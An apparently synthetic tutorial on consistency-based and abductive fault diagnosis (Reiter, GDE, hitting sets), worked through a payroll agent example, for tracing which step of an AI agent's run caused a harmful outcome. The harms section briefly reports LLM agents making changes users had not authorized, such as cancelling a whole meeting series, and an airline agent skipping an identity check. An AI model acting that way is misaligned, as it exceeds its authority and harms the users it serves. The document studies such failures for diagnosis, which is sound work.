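# Using formal fault diagnosis to find what caused an AI agent's failure

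## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Fault diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence that infers which parts of a malfunctioning system could be at fault. It needs a model of how the system should behave and observations of how it did behave. Researchers worked out much of its logic in the 1980s, with electronic circuits as their main example, and later applied it to plans and robots. The open question is whether the same logic can identify which of an AI agent's actions or beliefs caused a harmful outcome.

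### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe a loop in which the agent perceives its environment, updates its internal state and acts, and the action changes what it perceives next. The loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. Some agents are robots that follow a plan. Others consist of a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text, connected to tools such as a database or a payment system. An action is anything the agent does to change the world or to get information from it, such as making a bank transfer, querying a database or closing a gripper.

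A belief is something the agent takes to be true when it chooses an action. An agent can act on a false belief. *Using Platform Models for a Guided Explanatory Diagnosis Generation for Mobile Robots* (Habering, Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2021) describes a robot that drops a workpiece, has no sensor to detect the loss, and proceeds as if it had put the piece on the machine. Theorists often represent belief under uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) points out that this distribution is usually too large to write down for an agent that reads and writes ordinary language. An investigator therefore has to infer an LLM agent's beliefs from what it wrote and did.

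The trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, outputs, actions and tool results in one run. Huo and colleagues use the word for the record of a run, which includes four kinds of information at each step: the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action it takes, and what the environment returns. It is safer to call that record the log and distinguish it from the run, because a log contains only what somebody arranged to capture. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, explains that developers attach wrappers and hooks to the running agent, and that these differ in what they capture. One logging system stores the inputs and results of every tool call but no stated reasoning, while another leaves out the permissions under which the agent acted. Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide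 sufficient evidence. For example, ten thousand lines of timestamps would not show the amount an agent sent to a payment tool.

Long runs make the cause of a failure harder to find. A conventional program often halts with an error message where it fails, while an LLM agent can misread its instructions in the first step and show no sign of trouble until the end. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps per run, so many steps that did not cause the failure can come between the mistake and its visible result.

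### Fault, failure and symptom

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault doesn't always lead to a failure. For example, a mistake in a payroll program's leap-year rule is a fault that lies dormant most of the time, causing no error. Even an active fault may produce an error that never affects the service the program delivers.

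The words "adjudged or hypothesized" are important because people usually infer a fault by reasoning, and that reasoning can be wrong. Only occasionally does a technician see direct evidence, such as a burn mark on a chip.

An investigator starts from a symptom, which *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) defines as any difference between a prediction and an observation. If the model of a circuit predicts 12 at an output and the meter reads 10, the symptom is "10, not 12". A failure produces no symptom until someone makes the observation. For example, a worker who is underpaid but has not opened the bank statement has no symptom to investigate yet.

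### Components, a system description and observations

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) uses three inputs for a diagnosis. The components are a finite set of things that could be at fault. The system description is a set of logical sentences about how the components behave and connect. The observations are logical sentences that state what somebody measured.

The device that ties them together is a predicate, AB(c), which reads "component c is abnormal". Every rule about behaviour applies only on condition that the component is not abnormal. For an AND gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, the rule is:

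ANDG(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = and(in1(x), in2(x))

This rule means that if x is an AND gate and is not abnormal, its output is the AND of its two inputs. If the gate is abnormal, the rule allows any output. An engineer who knows how components fail can add fault modes, which are specific ways a component can go wrong, but Reiter's theory works without them.

A diagnostic problem exists when the system description and the observations, taken together with the assumption that every component is healthy, contradict each other. Writing SD for the system description and OBS for the observations, the following set is inconsistent:

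SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₙ)}

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. For inputs 1, 0 and 1, the total is two, or 10 in binary, so the sum output should be 0 and the carry output 1. The physical circuit instead gives a sum of 1 and a carry of 0, so the five gates cannot all be healthy. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components that, if abnormal, would remove the contradiction between the expected and observed outputs.

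The choice of components determines which answers are possible. De Kleer and Williams call this the grain size of the diagnosis. An analyst who treats a whole agent as one component can learn only that the agent was at fault, which the analyst already knew.

The diagnosis also depends on the system description. De Kleer and Williams write that troubleshooting presumes the model is correct and treats every mismatch as evidence of a fault in the artifact. That is reasonable for a circuit, since a designer drew the schematic. For an agent, somebody has to write the description, perhaps after the failure, and a mistake in it will make a correct step look faulty. A mistaken description can also hide a real fault, because if the observations fit the description, Reiter's definition returns the empty set as the only diagnosis, meaning that nothing is abnormal.

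### Harm and task failure

That empty answer is a danger with agents because an agent can complete its task and still do harm. If the system description covers only the task, such a run produces no symptom.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured something close to this in 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel a single meeting in a recurring series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task once. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included a change that the user had not authorized. The 12.8% figure is somewhat inflated because it includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question, and the benchmark automatically counts the goal in those tasks as met.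 On the other 156 tasks, the share is 4.1%. The benchmark also counts all unauthorized changes equally, regardless of how much damage they did.

The reported shares are larger for robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulator tests in which tabletop robot policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In a second set of simulated tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

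An agent can also break a rule without doing harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. Nobody is harmed on that call, but the next caller may have guessed the reference. For diagnosis to catch such cases, the analyst has to write constraints such as "verify the caller" and "leave the other meetings alone" into the system description alongside the task.

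### Three different questions about one bad outcome

"What caused it?" can mean at least three things, and a correct answer to one may be a wrong answer to another. A lost luggage example from *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* (de Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2008) helps distinguish these meanings. A suitcase that should have flown from New York to Amsterdam does not appear on the baggage belt.

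Reiter's question is which component behaved abnormally. It may have been the sorting step, because the label reader it relies on confuses AMS, the code for Amsterdam, with AMM, the code for Amman.

*What sequence of events took place?* The sorter sent the suitcase to the wrong aircraft, a crew loaded it, and it is now in Jordan. McIlraith's *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving* extended formal diagnosis from what is wrong to what happened. In its example, a flashlight's bulb stops working if someone drops the flashlight or crushes the bulb. An investigator can be certain that the bulb is the abnormal component and still not know which event occurred. Habering and colleagues need both answers for their robots, which use the events to correct their picture of the world and the identity of the broken part to decide what to repair or avoid.

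*Which change would have prevented the outcome?* A second scan at the aircraft door would have caught the suitcase, but no component was abnormal just because nobody had installed a scanner there. If the Amsterdam flight had already left when the bag reached the sorter, even a perfect label reader would not have changed the outcome.

Recent work on LLM agents often doesn't separate these questions. Huo and colleagues describe failure analysis as determining whether the agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. *TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnosis tool for coding agents, searches for the earliest "decisive error", roughly the first step whose correction would have made the run succeed. That step shows where the failure could have been prevented, but a reader can easily assume it also shows which component was abnormal. Responsibility is a separate question. De Jonge and colleagues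 suggest that in the luggage case it may lie with whoever maintains the label reader.

### A payroll agent that underpays a worker

One small example is enough to compare the methods of diagnosis. In it, a payroll agent pays two workers, A and B, in five steps.

| Step | What it does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | computes worker A's wages | 60 |
| S2 | computes the bonus that each worker gets | 60 |
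| S3 | computes worker B's wages | 60 |
| T1 | pays A the sum of S1 and S2 | 120 |
| T2 | pays B the sum of S2 and S3 | 120 |

At first, the investigator's only evidence is the bank record, which shows that A received 100 and B received 120. The investigator has no log of the three intermediate amounts or the agent's reasoning.

The five steps are the components. The system description has one rule for each, in which the small letters stand for the amounts that the steps produce:

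- ¬AB(S1) → s1 = 60
- ¬AB(S2) → s2 = 60
- ¬AB(S3) → s3 = 60
- ¬AB(T1) → paid to A = s1 + s2
- ¬AB(T2) → paid to B = s2 + s3

The observations are "paid to A = 100" and "paid to B = 120". If all five steps were healthy, A would have received 120, so there is a diagnostic problem. The symptom is that A received 100 instead of 120, the failure is the underpayment, and the harm is that A is 20 short. The fault is unknown. The agent also failed its task if its instruction was "pay each worker wages plus bonus", but not if it was "run the payroll by Friday".

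The three questions are distinct in this example too: which step was abnormal, what amounts the agent computed and sent and in what order, and what would have got A the full 120. The third may be answerable first, because a check that held back any payment that didn't match the expected total would have caught this underpayment, whichever step went wrong. The diagnosis also depends on which components the model includes. If the agent read a timesheet with too few hours on it, S1 may have done its sum correctly, but the model contains no timesheet, so the diagnosis can only place the fault in the step that read it.

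### From circuits to agents

The payroll example has the same structure as a circuit that de Kleer and Williams used in 1987, but its amounts are ten times larger. In the circuit, three multipliers feed two adders, and the middle multiplier feeds both. One adder outputs 10 instead of 12, while the other correctly outputs 12. The reasoning doesn't depend on the parts being electronic. Reiter required only that the system can be described in a suitable logic, and named medicine and database updates as other uses. De Kleer and Williams allowed the parts of a system to be processes or even steps in a logical inference.

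Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues (1990) adapted methods from circuit debugging to a chess-playing planner, which traced a failed expectation back to the assumptions behind it. Later, de Jonge and colleagues stated exactly how a plan corresponds to a system being diagnosed: the actions are the components, and the variables that one action sets and a later action uses are the connections. Much of the method's appeal was that it requires a description of correct behaviour but no catalogue of everything that can go wrong. De Jonge and colleagues observe that such a catalogue is generally not available for actions.

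Some of the conditions that made circuits easy to diagnose do not hold in other domains. McIlraith explains that early work could leave actions out of the logic because testing a circuit does not disturb it and repair means swapping a part, whereas a biopsy changes the patient. De Kleer and Williams also assumed that a measured value stays the same and that no component works only some of the time. LLM agents routinely break these assumptions, since the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. An engineer can measure a circuit again and expect the same reading, but the payroll run is over, and a second run may pay A correctly.

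## Consistency-based diagnosis: finding which steps cannot all have been correct

In consistency-based diagnosis, an investigator starts from a contradiction, such as worker A being paid 100 when the payroll rules predict 120, and looks for the steps that could have been faulty. Reiter contrasted this with diagnosis from experience, used by MYCIN, a medical program that encoded human experts' rules of thumb.

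### What counts as a diagnosis

Let COMPONENTS be the full list of components, and let Δ be a set of them that the investigator proposes as faulty. Reiter calls Δ a diagnosis if the following set of statements is consistent and no smaller set inside Δ would also make it consistent:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS − Δ}

The investigator assumes that everything in Δ is abnormal and everything else is healthy, then checks whether this removes the contradiction. If Δ = {S1}, the step that computes A's wages, then the other four steps are assumed to be healthy. The bonus is therefore 60, B's wages are 60 and B receives 120, as the record shows. Since A received 100, S1 must have produced 40. A healthy S1 would have produced 60, but S1 is assumed to be abnormal, so there is no contradiction.

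The bonus step S2 fails the same test on its own. A's payment of 100 would require a bonus of 40. B gets the same bonus, so B would also have received 100, but B received 120.

Reiter's principle of parsimony requires that no smaller set within Δ also pass the consistency test. A pair of steps can therefore qualify even when a single step outside the pair also does. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) later called any Δ that passes the consistency test a diagnosis, and called a diagnosis minimal if no smaller set within it is also a diagnosis.

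Reiter also proved that the investigator never has to assert that the members of a minimal diagnosis are abnormal. The investigator only has to stop assuming that they are healthy, because their faults follow from the health of the other components. For instance, if S1, T1 and T2 worked, A's payment implies a bonus of 40 and B's payment implies wages of 80, so S2 and S3 must both have gone wrong.

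### Conflicts and the sets that hit them

The investigator could test every possible Δ, smallest first. Five steps give only 32 sets, but a 40-step agent run gives more than a trillion. Reiter's alternative starts from conflicts, an idea he took from de Kleer's earlier work on electronic circuits. A conflict is a set of components {c₁, …, cₖ} that cannot all be healthy, which means that this set of statements is inconsistent:

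SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)}

A conflict is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a conflict. The payroll example has two minimal conflicts. One is {S1, S2, T1}, because if those three steps were healthy, A would have received 60 + 60 = 120.

The other conflict is {S1, S3, T1, T2}. Suppose these four steps were all healthy, and assume nothing about S2. S1 produced 60 and T1 paid A the sum of S1's and S2's outputs, so S2 must have produced 100 − 60 = 40. S3 also produced 60 and T2 paid B the sum of S2's and S3's outputs, so S2 must have produced 120 − 60 = 60. S2's output cannot have been both 40 and 60, so the four steps cannot all have been healthy.

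Every conflict contains at least one faulty component, so a diagnosis must be a hitting set, meaning a set that includes at least one member of each conflict. Conversely, if a set Δ hits every conflict, the components outside Δ do not contain a whole conflict, so it is consistent to assume that they are all healthy. This gives Reiter's central theorem, that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

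S1 and T1 belong to both payroll conflicts, so each is a hitting set by itself. S2 belongs only to {S1, S2, T1} and needs a partner from the other conflict. S3 and T2 can fill that role without making S2 redundant. That gives four minimal diagnoses:

| Minimal diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| {S1} | A's wages came out as 40 instead of 60 |
| {T1} | The amounts for A added up to 120, but the agent sent 100 |
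| {S2, S3} | The bonus came out as 40 and B's wages as 80 |
| {S2, T2} | The bonus came out as 40, and the agent sent B 120 when the amounts added up to 100 |

The list can change with new evidence. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), a classification of diagnosis algorithms, defines a conflict relative to everything currently known about the system, including later measurements. If the investigator recovers a log entry showing that the bonus was 60, only {S1} and {T1} remain on the list, whereas an entry showing 40 would leave only the two pairs.

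None of the four diagnoses predicts an entry of 50. Reiter worked through the equivalent circuit measurement and found that four new diagnoses, each with three faulty components, replace the old ones. In the payroll example, those components are S2, either S1 or T1, and either S3 or T2. An investigator who only crosses diagnoses off the original list would be left with no explanation.

### Building the hitting-set tree

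A program usually doesn't have all the conflicts at the start, because finding each one takes a call to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether logical statements contradict each other. Reiter's algorithm finds conflicts as it needs them while it builds a tree, level by level. In each call the program gives the prover a list of components to assume healthy, and the prover returns either a conflict among them or the answer that there is none. On the payroll example the process can run like this:

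1. The program gives the prover all five steps, and the prover returns {S1, S2, T1}. This conflict becomes the root of the tree, with one branch for each of its three members.
2. The branch for S1 leads to a node that represents the set {S1}. The program gives the prover the other four steps. They contain no conflict, so {S1} is a diagnosis. The same check succeeds for {T1}.
3. At the node for {S2}, the prover finds the conflict {S1, S3, T1, T2} among the remaining steps. S2 alone is therefore not enough, and the program adds a branch for each member of this conflict.
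4. The four new nodes represent {S1, S2}, {S2, S3}, {S2, T1} and {S2, T2}. The program closes {S1, S2} and {S2, T1} without calling the prover, because each contains a diagnosis it has already found. The prover finds no conflict outside {S2, S3} or outside {S2, T2}, so both are diagnoses.

The run calls the prover six times. The program saves work in several ways, including closing any node that contains a known diagnosis. It also closes a node if another node already represents the same set, as happens when two paths pick the same components in a different order.

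The program can also reuse conflicts. If the prover had returned {S1, S3, T1, T2} at the root, the nodes for S3 and T2 would both have needed another conflict. The prover could have found {S1, S2, T1} for S3, and the program could then have used it for T2 without calling the prover again.

Finally, the program corrects for conflicts that are larger than necessary. Suppose the prover had returned {S1, S2, S3, T1} at the root and later found the smaller conflict {S1, S2, T1}. The branch for S3 is then redundant, so the program cuts it and everything below it.

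*A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) showed that a mistake in that device can make the algorithm lose a correct diagnosis. Its example has the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. With the conflict {a, b} at the root, the algorithm reaches the hitting set {a, b} twice, once by choosing a then b and once by choosing b then a. It keeps the first copy and closes the other as a duplicate. Later the prover returns {b}, so the algorithm cuts the root's branch for a. The copy it kept was on that branch, so only {b, c} is left.

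Their repair replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have more than one parent. When a second path reaches the same set, the program links that path to the existing node instead of closing it. When the program cuts a branch, it deletes only the nodes that no other path reaches. It must also replace the oversized conflict with the smaller one, a step Reiter discussed in his text but left out of the written algorithm. Greiner and colleagues proved that the revised version finds every minimal hitting set. The bug could arise only when the prover returned conflicts that were not minimal, but it was serious for an investigator because an incomplete list of explanations would look complete.

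### How the General Diagnostic Engine finds conflicts

Reiter left open how the prover finds a conflict. De Kleer and Williams built the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), which finds conflicts as a by-product of predicting values. It stores each value with the components that must be healthy for the value to hold.

In the payroll example, the value s1 = 60 depends on {S1} and s2 = 60 depends on {S2}. Adding them by T1's rule gives a predicted payment to A of 120, which depends on {S1, S2, T1}. The observed payment of 100 comes from the bank record, so it depends on no component. The predicted and observed payments disagree, so {S1, S2, T1}, which GDE has already recorded, is a conflict.

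GDE also works backwards from results to inputs. It computes the bonus s2 = 40 from A's payment of 100 and s1 = 60, so this value depends on {S1, T1}. It then combines that bonus with s3 = 60 and T2's rule to predict that B receives 100, a value that depends on {S1, S3, T1, T2}. The bank record shows 120, so {S1, S3, T1, T2} is the other conflict.

B's payment was correct, but it is still evidence about A's because it rules out the bonus step (S2) as the only faulty one. An investigator who collected only the records that looked wrong would have kept {S2} as a third single-step explanation.

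Once GDE has both payments, it holds these values for the three amounts that nobody recorded:

| Amount | Value | Steps that must be healthy |
|---|---|---|
| A's wages (s1) | 60 | {S1} |
| | 40 | {S2, T1} or {S3, T1, T2} |
| Bonus (s2) | 60 | {S2} or {S3, T2} |
| | 40 | {S1, T1} |
| B's wages (s3) | 60 | {S3} or {S2, T2} |
| | 80 | {S1, T1, T2} |

The table also shows that S1 and T1 cannot both be healthy if a further log entry records a bonus of 60, because together they imply a bonus of 40.

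GDE first derives the values that depend on the fewest components, and it stops reasoning from any set that contains a known conflict, so the conflicts it finds are minimal. If its inference rules are too limited to derive some value, it may miss a conflict and leave too many candidates on the list. It will not remove a correct candidate as long as the system description is right.

### Compiling the problem for a solver

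Many current programs search for diagnoses directly, without finding conflicts first. They use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which looks for true and false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. The analyst translates the system description and the observations into one formula, whose variables include AB(S1), AB(S2) and the rest. In any solution, the components whose AB variables are true form a diagnosis.

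To get the smallest diagnoses first, the analyst limits how many AB variables may be true. With a limit of one, the payroll formula has two solutions, {S1} and {T1}. The analyst then adds clauses that rule out any set containing S1 or T1 and raises the limit to two. The solver returns {S2, S3} and {S2, T2}. A SAT solver handles only true and false, so the analyst has to write the amounts in binary. A constraint solver, a related kind of program, can work with the numbers directly.

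*A Novel SAT-Based Approach to Model Based Diagnosis* (Metodi, Stern and colleagues, 2014) combined such a translation with preprocessing that simplifies the problem first. It reports finding diagnoses with the fewest possible faults for all of two standard sets of test circuits, ISCAS-85 and 74XXX, which no earlier method had managed. According to *Challenges for Model-Based Diagnosis* (Pill and de Kleer, 2024), direct search now seems to be at least as fast as the original conflict-based algorithms, although Reiter had expected it to be slow. Conflicts still help explain a result. For example, the conflict {S1, S3, T1, T2} shows why S2 alone is not a solution, which a list of solutions does not explain.

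### Cost and the single-fault assumption

No solver, however fast, can decide in every case whether a set of statements in full first-order logic, the language of Reiter's theory, is consistent. Reiter notes that consistency can be decided for many practical systems, including Boolean circuits and systems of linear equations, and the payroll example is a system of linear equations. But the number of possible diagnoses still doubles with each added component, and it grows faster if the description includes several fault modes for each one. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter concede that listing all the conflicts and diagnoses by brute force is impractical, and that a working system has to concentrate on some of them.

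De Kleer and Williams point out that most components in a circuit interact with only a few others, so GDE can ignore most combinations. An LLM agent's run may not have this sparse structure. If each step can read everything the agent has written so far, the final result may depend on every earlier step, and a bad result may yield just one conflict that contains the whole run. Each step would then be a possible explanation by itself, so the conflict would not help the investigator narrow the search.

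The usual shortcut is to assume that only one component failed. The candidates are then the components that appear in every conflict, which in the payroll example are S1 and T1. A 40-step run has only 40 possible single failures, compared with 780 possible pairs. Reiter's tree allows a compromise, because the program can stop at any level and return all the diagnoses up to that size.

Reiter argues for preferring single faults because components normally fail independently, so two failures at once are less likely than one. That assumption is fair for gates on a circuit board but weaker when one event can disable several components. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies such a case in rain gauges. A dust storm can block a cluster of neighbouring gauges, and each blocked gauge then reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Existing detection methods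 did well on scattered faults but struggled with large clusters. Tematelewo built three new methods that used consistency-based diagnosis to judge all the gauges jointly, and the two that incorporated statistical models of rainfall did better on the clusters.

Agents are probably closer to the rain gauges. One mistake, such as misreading the pay period in its instructions, can lead an agent to get several workers' wages wrong. In Reiter's logic, a rule like AB(c₁) → AB(c₂) can state that a fault in one component causes a fault in another, but somebody has to anticipate the link and write the rule. In the payroll case, the single-fault assumption also removes every explanation in which the bonus was wrong. If the bonus was wrong, the investigator would repair a correct step and the error could return at the next payroll.

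### What a weak fault model allows

The payroll description defines only how each step behaves when it is healthy, which makes it a weak fault model. An abnormal S1 may therefore output 40, a million or even the correct 60.

With such a model, every set of steps that contains a diagnosis is also a diagnosis. Declaring another step abnormal only removes that step's rule, and removing a rule cannot create a contradiction. De Kleer and colleagues prove this for any description in which AB never appears negated after the rules are converted to "or" statements. The payroll rules meet this condition. For example, ¬AB(S1) → s1 = 60 is equivalent to AB(S1) ∨ s1 = 60.

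This property lets four minimal diagnoses represent the full list of 27. There are 32 possible sets of payroll steps, and the two bank entries rule out only five of them: the empty set, {S2}, {S3}, {T2} and {S3, T2}.

It also means that diagnosis with a weak model can never establish that a component is healthy, though it can establish that a component is faulty when that component appears in every minimal diagnosis. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) uses a circuit in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The OR gate's other input is 1, so its output should be 1 whatever the AND gate does, but the output is 0. The OR gate alone is the minimal diagnosis. The two gates together are also a diagnosis, even though a fault in the AND gate would make no difference.

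An analyst can exonerate some steps by defining "abnormal" more narrowly. De Kleer and colleagues discuss a convention under which a component counts as abnormal only if it gave a wrong output on this occasion. The weak model allows {S1, S2} as a diagnosis, because S2 could be abnormal and still have produced 60. The narrower convention rules it out, because the bonus must have been right if S3 and T2 are healthy. The choice matters for an LLM agent because a model can reach the correct number by bad reasoning. The narrower definition is enough to explain A's missing 20, but an engineer trying to prevent the next failure would also want to know about the bad reasoning.

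The more serious weakness is that the method accepts physically impossible explanations. Suppose the bank record showed that A had received 1,000,000 instead of 100. The conflicts and the four minimal diagnoses would be the same, but {S2, S3} would require a bonus of 999,940 and wages of −999,820 for B. The method would still accept this diagnosis because the description doesn't rule out negative wages, even though no payroll produces them.

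De Kleer and colleagues give an example of a circuit with two inverters in a row. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so an input of 0 should come out of the pair as 0, but the observed output is 1. A weak model allows a fault in the first inverter, the second or both. But if these inverters can fail only by sticking at 0 or by passing their input through unchanged, they cannot both have failed. The second would have to have passed a 1 through, since its output is not 0. The first would then have to have turned a 0 into a 1, which neither kind of failure does.

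Struss and Dressler (1989) argued in *"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine* that GDE lacked an important part of diagnostic reasoning, knowledge of how faulty components may behave. They extended it with strong fault models, which supply that knowledge. Collins (1994) wrote that diagnostic methods at the time either depended on explicit fault models or tended to give unintuitive results.

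### What the method needs from an agent

To apply this to an agent, an analyst needs a usable statement of correct behaviour for every step. Pill and de Kleer still list where the diagnosis model comes from as one of the field's open challenges. The statement is easy to write for a payroll sum but much harder for a step such as "decide what this email is asking for".

The statement does not have to specify a single right answer. One of Reiter's sample rules gives only a range for a normal adult's heart rate, 70 to 90 beats per minute. An analyst could likewise require that every amount in a summary also appear in the source document. However, a loose rule produces fewer conflicts and can lead the analyst to suspect the wrong steps.

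In the payroll example, suppose nobody knows exactly what the bonus should have been, so the rule for S2 requires only that it lie between 0 and 100. A bonus of 40 is then acceptable, and {S1, S2, T1} is no longer a conflict. The conflict {S1, S3, T1, T2} remains because its derivation never used S2's rule. The minimal diagnoses become {S1}, {S3}, {T1} and {T2}. Although the bank record is the same, the bonus step no longer appears in any minimal diagnosis, and each of the two steps that handled B's pay, S3 and T2, is now a diagnosis by itself. A step with no rule can never appear in a minimal diagnosis, however badly it performed.

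The analyst also needs a complete list of components in advance. Reiter acknowledges that his theory cannot handle a bridge fault, an accidental connection between two wires, because the connection is not on the list. The timesheet missing from the payroll model is the same kind of gap.

The observations must also be right, since the method takes them as given. If a log entry might be false, the analyst can treat it as one more component. Its rule would be that if the entry is not abnormal, the recorded amount equals the amount paid. Pill and de Kleer note that measurements can be parts of the system in this way.

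Even a correct diagnosis may not tell the investigator everything they want to know. Pill and de Kleer give the example of a blown fuse. The fuse is broken, but a bare wire in the attic caused it to blow, so replacing the fuse restores the lights only for a while. Diagnostic models rarely describe how one fault causes another, so an agent's transfer step could be the abnormal component even though something the agent read much earlier caused its error.

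For LLM agents, loose rules are likely to bias the diagnosis toward identifying a tool call as the fault, even when the agent had misunderstood the request. This is because exact rules are easiest to write for arithmetic, database queries and payments, while the steps in which the model interprets an instruction or judges a document will have vague rules or none.

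## Abductive diagnosis: explaining the outcome by known kinds of fault

Consistency-based diagnosis accepts a fault if assuming it removes the contradiction. Abductive diagnosis also requires the outcome to follow from the fault. To blame S1, the step that computes worker A's wages, the investigator has to name something that went wrong in S1 and show that it leads to a payment of 100.

### Deriving the outcome from the fault

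Let H be a set of hypotheses about what the components did, each saying that a component worked normally or failed in some specific way. H is an abductive diagnosis if it meets two conditions:

- SD ∪ H ⊨ OBS
- SD ∪ H is consistent

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the right side must be true whenever everything on the left is true. The second condition is needed because contradictory statements entail everything, so without it an impossible hypothesis would explain any outcome. Many versions also require that H contain nothing unnecessary.

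*Analysis of notions of diagnosis* (Lucas, 1998) gives a small medical example. Influenza causes fever and an infection of the windpipe and bronchial tubes. The infection causes a sore throat, and in a patient with asthma it also causes shortness of breath. If a patient has a fever and a sore throat but breathes normally, influenza with the infection explains both findings. The diagnosis cannot include asthma, because the patient would then be short of breath. A patient with a fever and no sore throat has no diagnosis, because influenza would have caused both. If a diagnosis only had to be consistent with the findings, this patient could be diagnosed as having no disease, since none of the rules requires a fever to have a cause.

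Poole, in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, distinguishes abductive from consistency-based diagnosis by the direction of entailment. An abductive diagnosis entails the observations, whereas in consistency-based diagnosis the observations entail that at least one of the diagnoses is true.

The payroll model from the previous section has no abductive diagnosis, because it is a weak fault model. An abnormal S1 may output any amount, so AB(S1) doesn't entail that A received 100. Abduction needs a strong fault model, with a rule for each way a component can fail. For a gate that can stick at 0, the rule is:

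STUCK0(x) → out(x) = 0

A collection of such rules is a fault library.

### Covering theory and Theorist

Peng and Reggia's covering theory is the simplest form of abductive diagnosis. It uses a list of disorders, a list of findings, and a table of which disorders can cause which findings. It assumes that a set of disorders can cause exactly the findings that its members can cause individually. A set covers the observed findings if it can cause all of them. A diagnosis is a covering set that would no longer cover the findings if any disorder were removed.

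In the payroll example, the findings could be "A is underpaid" and "B is underpaid". An out-of-date pay rate in S1 can cause the first finding, one in S3 can cause the second, and one in the bonus step S2 can cause both. If only A is underpaid, {S1} and {S2} are both covers. {S2} is a cover even though B received the right amount, because the table lists effects that a disorder can have but need not have. Lucas calls this weak causality. Under strong causality, a cause always produces its effects, so B's correct payment would rule out S2.

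The covering theory also can't express one fault hiding another. Lucas gives the example of a lung infection, which normally causes a fever but usually doesn't in a patient who also has Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder. Similarly, an old rate in S1 would reduce A's pay to 100, but if T1 then paid twice, A would receive 200. The covering theory combines the faults' separate effects, so it would predict that A is both underpaid and overpaid.

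Theorist, a system that Poole developed with colleagues, can describe such interactions because it uses logical rules. The user supplies facts, which are always true, and possible hypotheses, which the program may assume. An explanation of an observation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies the observation.

Poole's running example is a pair of batteries in series. A healthy battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, a flat one gives between 0.3 and 1.2, and a shorted one gives 0. If the pair reads 1.3 volts, either one battery is shorted and the other is healthy, or both are flat. But the hypothesis "both are flat" implies only that the total is between 0.6 and 2.4 volts. To entail the reading, the hypothesis has to include the voltages, for example "battery 1 is flat at 0.6 volts and battery 2 is flat at 0.7". Including such values makes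 abduction usable with imprecise faults, but it can also make an explanation empty, which becomes a problem with agents.

### Choosing which observations need an explanation

Console and Torasso showed in 1991 that consistency-based and abductive diagnosis are the ends of one spectrum. Theseider Dupré's *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* restates their definition in terms of behavioural modes. Each component is in exactly one mode, either normal or one of its fault modes, and a candidate diagnosis assigns a mode to every component. The analyst picks a subset of the observations, OBS⁺. A candidate is a diagnosis if it is consistent with all the observations and entails those in OBS⁺.

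Diagnosis is consistency-based if OBS⁺, the set of observations that a diagnosis must explain, is empty, and abductive if OBS⁺ contains every observation. Console and Torasso recommend choosing OBS⁺ according to how complete the model is. Requiring an explanation for an observation makes sense if the model includes all of the observation's possible causes. Otherwise, the requirement may rule out the true fault because the model omits the link between that fault and the observation.

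If every assignment of modes predicts an exact value for everything the investigator can observe, it makes no difference whether a diagnosis must imply the observation or only be consistent with it. Theseider Dupré's proof is that if an assignment predicts exactly one value and that value is consistent with the observation, the assignment implies the observation.

Consistency-based and abductive diagnosis give different results when a fault does not entail a definite outcome. Theseider Dupré describes a tank with a faulty pump and a control system that reduces the outflow to compensate. A model that tracks only whether each flow is too high or too low cannot predict whether the level will keep falling. The pump fault is consistent with any later trend in the level but entails none, so it is always a consistency-based diagnosis of that trend and never an abductive one. The analyst can fix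 this by adding a hypothesis such as "the control system is more than making up for the pump", which entails that the level starts to recover.

### How hard the search is

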